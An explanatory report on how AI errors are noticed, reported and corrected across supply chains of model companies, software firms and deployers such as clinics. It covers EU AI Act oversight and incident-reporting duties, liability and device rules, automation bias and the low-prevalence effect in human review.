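# Human oversight and error feedback between AI providers and deployers

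## The parties in an AI supply chain and the path of an error

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations whose components and services together make an AI system work. Few organisations that use AI build all of it themselves. One company trains a model, another builds a product around it, and a hospital or employer runs the product. Data suppliers, cloud hosts and chip makers support them all. When the system makes a mistake, the person who sees it often works for a different organisation from the person who could fix it. Human oversight lets people check the system and stop it, and error feedback means reporting mistakes to someone who can fix them.

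### A clinic, its suppliers and one wrong draft

In one example supply chain, a model company supplies a large language model, a program that writes text in response to text. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that takes in a patient's message and medical record and drafts a reply. A clinic runs the tool. A doctor at the clinic edits, approves or discards each draft, and the patient receives whatever the doctor sends.

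The software firm is the provider because it supplies the system under its own name. The model company is an upstream provider because it supplies a component. The clinic is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority, and the doctor is the reviewer.

Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease writes that her knee hurts and asks what she can take. The tool produces a friendly, fluent draft that recommends ibuprofen, which people with her condition should generally avoid.

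One such supply chain produces AI-drafted replies to patients. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, announced a pilot of this function in April 2023. Many US health systems have since rolled it out broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. The live pilots ran mainly inside Epic's software and often combined OpenAI's GPT-4 model with the institution's own customisation, so OpenAI, Epic and the institution had often all shaped a draft before any doctor saw it.

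Burke and Schellmann (2024) described a similar chain in medical note-taking in their Associated Press report, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. OpenAI made the speech-recognition model Whisper, the firm Nabla built a transcription tool on it, and more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems had started using that tool. Whisper sometimes added sentences that nobody had spoken. Medical centres adopted tools built on Whisper although OpenAI had warned against using it in "high-risk domains".

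### Human oversight and automation bias

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or halt it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation must assign the role to someone and train that person. The overseer also needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. They warn that oversight without control creates an illusion, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

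People use the phrase for at least three activities. The most familiar is approving each output, as the doctor does with each draft. This approval can stop a particular error before it does harm, but the doctor judges one draft at a time and sees only her own patients' messages.

Monitoring a running system is a different job from checking individual replies. The person who does it, at the clinic or the software firm, tracks the drafts as a whole and may not read any of them closely. They would notice if doctors suddenly began to discard twice as many drafts as last week, and they have the authority to switch the tool off.

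Auditors review samples or totals after the fact. A senior doctor might compare two hundred sent replies a month with the patients' records, or an analyst might check whether drafts go wrong more often for patients who write in a second language. An audit comes too late to help the patients in the sample, but it can expose a pattern that no individual doctor would see often enough to recognise.

Gaube and colleagues instead divide the field into layers. Their real-time layer includes both approving and stopping. In a systemic layer, someone such as a system designer watches for declining performance across many cases and retrains the model. In a compliance layer, an officer at a hospital might use patient reports to demand that retraining. These people may work for different organisations, so oversight depends on error feedback.

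Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the system failed to flag. The doctor shows the first form if she approves the ibuprofen draft while the kidney diagnosis is on the same screen. She would show the second if the tool also marked urgent messages, failed to mark one about chest pain, and she left that message until evening because it was unmarked. How often reviewers make such errors has to be measured by experiment, but the tendency itself makes a doctor's approval weak evidence that a draft was right.

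### Six steps from a wrong draft to a correction everywhere

Error feedback means passing information about errors from the people who notice them to whoever can fix them, and passing the fix back to users. For the ibuprofen draft, this takes six steps. Someone notices the error, records it, and reports it to the software firm. The firm traces the cause, someone corrects it, and the correction reaches every clinic that runs the tool.

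The doctor has the first chance to notice an error. If she misses it through automation bias or hurry, the next chance falls to a pharmacist or the patient, who may have no way of knowing that the advice is bad. Sometimes the evidence needed to confirm an error no longer exists. Nabla's tool erased the original audio for what the firm called data safety reasons, so a clinician who doubted a sentence in a note could not check it against the recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

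A good deal of information is probably lost at the recording stage. The doctor deletes "ibuprofen", types "paracetamol" and sends the reply. Her patient is safe, and nobody else learns that anything went wrong. The clinic's software may log the edit, but edits alone are a poor signal of error. The pilots in the scoping review showed a near-universal need for clinicians to edit drafts before sending them, so a correction of dangerous advice sits in the log among changes of tone and length. A useful record would include the draft, the patient's message, the parts of the medical record that the tool retrieved, the versions and settings in force, and a brief note on what was wrong. A busy doctor has little reason to record all that about a mistake she has already fixed.

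Even a good record cannot help other clinics until the software firm receives it. The clinic's IT desk may close the case as a one-off. Privacy rules may keep the patient's message, which is the main evidence, inside the clinic. A report that does get through may look like noise. When users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers in August 2025, the company could not at first tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to faulty exchanges, particularly ones that users had not reported.

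Then the firm has to find the cause, and the ibuprofen draft has at least four candidates:

- The model may handle the link between ibuprofen and kidney disease unreliably.
- The tool may have failed to pass the diagnosis to the model.
- The clinic may have chosen a setting under which the tool retrieves only the latest visit, when the patient came about something else.
- The fault may lie in use: nobody at the clinic ever entered the diagnosis in the record.

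All four produce the same draft but need different repairs by different people, so guessing the wrong one leaves the fault in place.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how misleading symptoms can be. In March and April 2026, people complained that Claude had got worse, and many of the complaints came from users of the company's programming tool. Engineers traced the complaints to three changes in the products around the model. On March 4 the company lowered a default setting for how long the model reasons. On March 26 it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and on April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, patchy decline. Internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and engineers needed more than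 a week to find and confirm the deletion bug.

Each party can correct only what it has the power to change. The software firm cannot retrain the model company's model, but it can add a check that compares every drug in a draft with the patient's diagnoses. A repair can also introduce a new fault. In August 2025, to fix a precision problem, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each word Claude writes and removed an older workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to corrupt answers.

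The last step is getting the correction to everyone the error affected. When Anthropic fixed a separate fault that sent some requests to the wrong servers, it began deploying the fix on September 4, 2025. The rollout finished on its own platform and Google's cloud service by September 16, and on Amazon's by September 18, so customers of the same model got the fix on different dates. A clinic with its own customised version of the drafting tool might wait longer. A software update also can't help a patient who has already read the old reply and bought the ibuprofen, so someone has to find her.

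An error is corrected at every clinic only if all six steps succeed, so a chain of fairly reliable steps can still fail for nearly half of errors. For example, if each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 53% of errors (0.9⁶) would be corrected at every clinic. The 90% is an assumption for illustration, and real steps are not independent, since a careful record makes both reporting and tracing easier.

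### Why a chain hides the cause

Anthropic's engineers were investigating their own company's products, so they could read the code and the instructions, and they knew what had changed and when. Nobody in the clinic's supply chain has all of this information.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a chain beyond which a given party cannot see. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but may not know who is involved further along the chain. The clinic knows the software firm and may know which model the firm uses, but the model company, which knows the software firm as a customer, may never have heard of the clinic.

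Knowing another party's name does not help much with diagnosing an error either. The clinic normally has no access to the model or to details of its training and testing, and the model company knows little about kidney patients' messages or the doctor's working day. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party knows or controls enough of both production and use to assess the risks reliably. They base this on how cloud services and contracts work and do not measure what particular firms can see, so firms in some chains will be able to see more than firms in others.

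*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies confidentiality as the most likely reason suppliers fail to pass on what they know about risks. It adds two obstacles that openness would not remove. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the way components interact and appear only once the system is in use.

This can happen through system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt and sees only its own contribution. Suppose the software firm tells the model to keep replies short, and the clinic tells it to give practical self-care advice before offering an appointment. Both instructions are reasonable, but together they may lead the model to recommend a painkiller and leave out the warning about kidneys to keep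 the reply short. Each organisation could test its own prompt and find nothing wrong. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Engineers found the effect by removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The clinic could not test the combined prompts this way because it cannot read the firm's prompt.

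Shared components spread faults and make them harder to trace. An application inherits the biases and defects of the service it is built on, as Cobbe and colleagues note, and its developer may not know about them until the application behaves oddly. If the model company's model is weak on kidney disease, the weakness can surface in a dozen firms' differently named products, and each firm may spend weeks searching its own code for the cause.

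Suppliers can also change a component without any action by the deployer. Cloud providers' service agreements commonly let them change or withdraw a service at will. They update models regularly, and customers may lack the visibility or staff to reassess each version. Components can also change by accident. The misrouting fault of 2025 affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model when it began on August 5. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two software firms that had bought the same model through different sellers could therefore have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

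The bug behind the removed workaround was further upstream, in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for Google's TPU chips. A clinic with that fault in its drafts would have had to trace it through the software firm and the model company to a tool it had no reason to know existed.

### How concentrated and how deep real chains are

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) charts who supplies, funds, owns and partners with whom. The researchers started from 36 large model providers, ran automated web searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations. After they dropped names that rarely appeared, 4,520 remained, with 37,472 links. A lasting relationship can add one link to that total for each month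 of coverage. In a hand check of 50 extracted relationships, 45 were correct on every point, four had sources that the researchers could not check, and one had the wrong status.

| Established ties between companies | Companies | Share of ties held by the best-connected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80.0% |
| Ties about AI models | 1,204 | 84.6% |
| Ties about computing hardware | 740 | 85.5% |

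Because ties are concentrated, a fault at one of the best-connected companies can reach many deployers, and a single repair there can help all of them if the reports reach that company. The percentages are an imperfect measure of this concentration because they count publicly reported ties regardless of the money or traffic behind each one, and because a search that starts from large model providers will find the most ties around them. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting the ties by revenue would show even more concentration.

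To measure depth, they counted the organisations within two steps downstream of each supplier. Counting only links in which one organisation supplies another, they found 1,019 for Google and 852 for OpenAI. OpenAI had 311 direct supply links, including both its suppliers and its customers, so at least 541 of those 852 organisations received something from it only through an intermediary. These indirect recipients are at the limit of what Cobbe and colleagues think a company can normally see.

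These counts can overstate or understate how far an error would travel. One path in the map runs from OpenAI to ByteDance, which uses OpenAI's models, and on to a car brand whose dashboard assistant runs on ByteDance's own model. A defect in OpenAI's model would not reach the car by that path. The map also leaves out private deals, and the news rarely covers a small clinic buying a drafting tool. The deployer can also be more than two steps from the model company. ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and if the software firm buys its model the same way, the clinic is three steps away.

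## What the law requires of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides responsibility for an AI system mainly between its provider and its deployer, and gives suppliers of components a smaller share. It follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, so the heaviest duties fall on the company that puts the product on the market. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients.

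A tool that drafts replies to patients may not belong to either group. Even if the clinic's tool is high-risk, with the software firm as its provider and the clinic as its deployer, in practice the high-risk duties will not bind either of them before 2 December 2027.

### Design for oversight

*Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

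- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

The software firm might meet the first requirement by warning the clinic that the tool sometimes misses diagnoses in older records. It might meet the third by showing which parts of the record the tool retrieved, so the doctor could see that the kidney diagnosis was missing. A discard button lets her override a draft. Stopping the tool for the whole clinic needs a different control, probably one operated by a manager.

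Even if the firm supplied all of this, the doctor could still approve the ibuprofen draft. Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it sets no catch rate or minimum time per case. It specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

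### The clinic's own duties

*Article 26* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires the clinic, as a deployer, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not define "support", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A clinic that expected its doctor to clear forty drafts between appointments could argue that it had complied, since she was qualified, trained and free to discard any draft.

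The clinic must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, so it is partly responsible for incomplete medical records. If nobody at the clinic had entered the kidney diagnosis, the software firm could point to this duty.

Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, sets a different period. The logs should help an investigator reconstruct what the tool did, but Article 26 does not require the doctor to record why she changed a draft. If harm is discovered after seven months, the clinic may already have lawfully deleted the log.

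### Automation bias and who controls its causes

Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division does not match the causes psychologists have identified, which include tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, the social environment and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the clinic decides how many drafts the doctor gets, how much time she has and whether anyone interrupts her.

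Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a matter of giving notice. The software firm could add a paragraph on automation bias to its manual and consider the duty met. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so someone has to assess whether the measures work. They also find it plausible that deployers share the duty. They would interpret "training" and "support" in Article 26 in light of Article 14, and the clinic would then have to address the causes it controls. This is an interpretation by two legal scholars, and a court could instead conclude from the silence of Article 26 that deployers do not share the duty.

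The provider's duty may also lead a firm that fears liability for automation bias to build a tool that encourages doctors to distrust every draft. The clinic would then lose time as its doctors rewrote or discarded good drafts, and the doctors' own mistakes might harm patients.

Enforcing the duty would be difficult. If the doctor approves one bad draft, an investigator cannot tell from that decision alone whether she was biased, careless or unaware of the drug's effects. Showing bias normally requires evidence from many decisions, and re-creating the clinic's working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or look for signs of inattention in the timestamps of a reviewer's approvals. A log showing that the doctor approved sixty drafts at four seconds each would suggest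 inattention.

Providers and deployers sometimes disagree about whether an output was wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a provider of hiring software tells deployers that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold. The employer may still judge the result fair because the numbers are so small, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. A reviewer who accepts the list departs from the provider's standard without clearly making an error.

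### When the clinic must tell the software firm

Article 26(5) creates three escalating levels of reporting. First, deployers must monitor the system on the basis of its instructions and inform the provider "where relevant". Second, if a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the deployer must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and must suspend use. Third, a deployer that has identified a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

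Suppose the doctor notices the ibuprofen, deletes it and sends a safe reply. Nobody is harmed, so there is no serious incident. One bad draft may not give the clinic reason to think the tool is dangerous. If it doesn't, any duty to tell the provider about the error depends on the words "where relevant", which Article 26 does not define.

The same sentence refers to *Article 72*, on post-market monitoring, which in the European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. These data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. So the software firm must collect information, but the clinic's duty to supply it remains vague. The most information is lost about errors that reviewers catch, which could warn the firm before a patient is hurt.

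Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and base their monitoring on them, so the firm could state in the instructions that clinics should report every draft with a dangerous drug recommendation. A contract could include the same requirement. Without either, the clinic can decide for itself that a corrected draft was not relevant.

If several doctors find that the tool keeps overlooking kidney disease, the clinic reaches the second level and its duty to warn becomes much clearer. The clinic must also stop using the tool when it reports the risk, so a manager who depends on the tool has a reason to keep calling the errors isolated. This duty to warn covers only risks that arise from use according to the instructions, so it may not apply if the clinic caused the problem by choosing a setting that the instructions forbade.

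Banks and other financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. Police and other law-enforcement agencies do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. These two provisions may leave providers with less information about some of the uses where errors can do the most damage.

Monitoring must include an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems, again "where relevant". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, a second uses the score to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first system's provider recalibrates the score and makes it more accurate for elderly patients, the alarms may work less well, even though nobody has changed the alarm system.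 The alarm system's provider can find the cause only if someone reports the change in the score.

### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the patient took the ibuprofen and went into hospital with kidney failure, the case would probably qualify.

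The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where it happened. *Article 73*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the report as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, which must be reported even if a causal link is only suspected. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is a breach of EU law protecting individuals' interests that affects people in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

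The software firm's 15-day reporting period may start when the clinic learns of an incident, so a clinic that is slow to tell the firm could use up part of that time. If the clinic cannot reach the firm, Article 26 requires the clinic to follow the reporting rules itself.

After reporting, the firm must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence that a hurried repair might destroy, but it applies only to the provider. Article 73 does not stop the model company from updating its model during the investigation, which might make the faulty draft impossible to reproduce.

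For medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. So if the clinic's tool were a medical device, the patient's kidney failure would fall under the reporting system in the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead. That regulation also sets reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and two days for manufacturers. It requires member states to encourage and enable health professionals to report, but does not itself oblige hospitals to do so. Under Article 26, the clinic would still have to tell the software firm.

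### Altered systems and component suppliers

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even without meaning to, if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

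Schnurr illustrates this with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off, using a setting that the supplier provides. Retrieving only the latest visit, as the clinic does, resembles lowering the cut-off, and the clinic would probably remain a deployer if the software firm had offered and tested that setting. If the clinic reprogrammed the tool to send drafts without a doctor's approval, it would probably become the provider, because it would have removed the human oversight that the assessment relied on.

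The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must help its successor, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that this help includes providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the company that changes a system to tell the original provider. The software firm might therefore never learn that an altered version exists or what goes wrong with it.

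Article 25(4) requires the provider and suppliers such as the model company to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can serve many purposes. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to the companies behind such models and to penalise breaches. The final regulation names AI models among the supplies that the agreement must cover. It also makes breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

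The amended article still leaves the content of the agreement largely to the parties. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes that suppliers should pass on newly identified risks, updates and news of serious incidents, including incidents in other customers' products that use the same component. For example, if another firm had already found that the model was weak on kidney disease, a warning from the supplier could save the software firm from having to discover this itself.

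A provider must keep the logs under its control, but a firm that reaches a model over the internet typically cannot see the model company's logs. Article 73 does not oblige suppliers to help investigate a serious incident, so any such duty has to come from the agreement under Article 25(4).

The agreement is hardest to make in a long chain. If the software firm buys its model through a cloud company, it may have no contract with the model company. Schnurr recommends passing information along existing contracts, from the model company to the cloud company and then to the software firm. He would impose the duty only on a supplier with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. On that reading, the model company would owe the software firm nothing directly under Article 25(4), and the cloud company could demand information on the firm's behalf only as far as its own contract with the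 model company allowed.

Schnurr wrote both papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to. A narrow duty would suit large suppliers, so his recommendation calls for caution. But the practical difficulty he describes is real, because a firm cannot sign an agreement with a company it cannot identify.

### When the duties take effect

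The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73 formally begin to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product-safety law can replace some AI Act duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on post-market monitoring plans |
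| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The first row is misleading on its own. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, because they are in Chapter IX of the Act and the amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk, and Section 2 sets the requirements that post-market monitoring is supposed to check compliance with. Until those sections apply, a provider has no high-risk system to monitor or report on. The practical starting dates are therefore 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, although no provision states this outright.

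Many systems will be exempt even then, because a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's preamble, one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the software firm launched its tool in November 2027 as an Annex III system, it could keep selling the same design to new clinics without meeting the high-risk duties. AI products rarely stay the same for long, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change.

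Guidance on monitoring plans is also late. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* shows the old and new wording of the rule. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, but now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

The Commission's guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and consulted on it until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It wrote the draft assuming that the duties would start in August 2026. In June 2026 it was still preparing the guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification, according to Schnurr. The July regulation requires Commission guidelines to also cover deployers' duties under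 Article 26, which may eventually clarify what "where relevant" means.

The market surveillance authorities that should receive the reports may not be ready either. Most member states were not on track to have them in place by 2 August 2026, according to the law blog Data Protection Report.

One duty towards reviewers already applies to every AI system. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026, and they now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The clinic must therefore do something to help its doctor understand the tool, but the AI Act does not yet require it to report her corrections to anyone.

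### Product liability and device reporting

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, gives the software firm a financial reason to look for errors. It treats software as a product, and a patient injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. Article 11 of the directive removes this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the matter was within the manufacturer's control. If the firm learns that its tool overlooks old diagnoses and could send every clinic a correction but does not, it cannot escape liability by proving that the tool was safe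 when it was released.

The doctor's approval does not protect the firm either, because under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The firm might recover part of the money from the clinic under national law. The directive generally leaves the clinic's own liability to national law, unless the clinic substantially modified the tool outside the firm's control. The directive does not require the firm or the clinic to report an error.

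US medical device law is more specific about reporting. Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets separate reporting duties for manufacturers and for "device user facilities", which include hospitals and nursing homes.

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| User facility | Death | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
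| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | FDA | 5 work days |

A US hospital must therefore tell the manufacturer about a death or serious injury by a fixed deadline, even if user error contributed to it. This makes it harder to avoid reporting a case by blaming the reviewer. A hospital does not have to report a malfunction that harmed nobody, but the manufacturer must report one it learns of if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Much as in Europe, the error in the doctor's corrected draft may go unreported, because the hospital does not have to report it and the manufacturer, which would have to, may never learn of it.

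The rules would also exclude many clinics, because a physician's office does not count as a user facility. They apply only to medical devices, and a tool for drafting messages may not be one.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since 1 January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. The law sets no standard for how carefully that person must read, and it does not require anyone to report errors to the software's supplier. If the doctor skims the ibuprofen draft and approves it, the clinic can send it without the notice, and the patient has no particular reason to question the advice.

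## What reviewers, deployers and providers can each detect

California's notice law and the EU AI Act both rely on a person to check an AI system's output, but neither specifies how many errors that person must catch. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many errors one reviewer is likely to catch, how many more a second is likely to catch, and which failures become visible only across many deployers.

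### One doctor and 10,000 drafts

Suppose the clinic's tool writes 10,000 drafts and 3% of them are wrong. The doctor catches a third of the wrong drafts and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Doctor rejects or changes | Doctor sends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Correct drafts | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |

She stops 100 errors and sends 200 to patients. She also flags 485 drafts that were fine, so only about one flag in six is right. These numbers are invented, but the assumed catch rate isn't unfairly low. In one study, physicians caught a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

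False alarms outnumber real catches because correct drafts are so much more common. If the tool improved until only 0.3% of drafts were wrong, and the doctor still flagged the same share of wrong drafts and the same share of correct ones, she would catch 10 errors and flag about 500 correct drafts. Only one flag in 51 would be right, which would give her a reason to stop acting on her suspicions.

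*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the accuracy after review as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong and *q* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. The doctor therefore raises accuracy from 97% to 98%. The formula leaves out false alarms, which take up her time and can lead her to introduce mistakes. If she spoiled one in every 50 correct drafts that she changed, she would lose about a tenth of the accuracy gain.

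A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer errors, because people may use a better tool more often. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half. If 1.5% of 30,000 drafts at the clinic were wrong, there would be 450 wrong drafts, and the doctor would send 300 of them.

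### Why a more accurate tool can lower the catch rate

The catch rate will probably fall as the AI tool improves and makes fewer errors, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the effect with driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions.

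Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of low prevalence in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The service's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The radiologists knew that the second session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. But if motivation mattered, it should have improved detection in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

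People seem to want more evidence before they speak up when the thing they are looking for is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. After hundreds of good drafts, the doctor may therefore be just as able to see that ibuprofen is wrong for a kidney patient, but she may need a stronger suspicion before she stops to check.

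The effect may be smaller in the clinic than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every item whether they had been right, and doctors seldom get such prompt feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. Most of this research is about searching images, so its numbers may not apply to reading text.

Reviewers may also be more likely to miss a kind of error when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening phone game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Dangerous painkiller advice could be that rare even if wrong drafts as a whole are not.

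Fewer errors can get through even when a reviewer's catch rate falls, if the drafts contain fewer errors to begin with. Suppose the software firm cuts the error rate from 3% to 1% and the doctor's catch rate drops from one third to one fifth. For every 10,000 drafts, she now sends 80 with errors instead of 200. But if her catch rate had dropped from 90% to 60%, she would send 40 instead of 30. When the error rate falls to a third of its old level, more errors can get through only if the reviewer used to catch more than two thirds of them.

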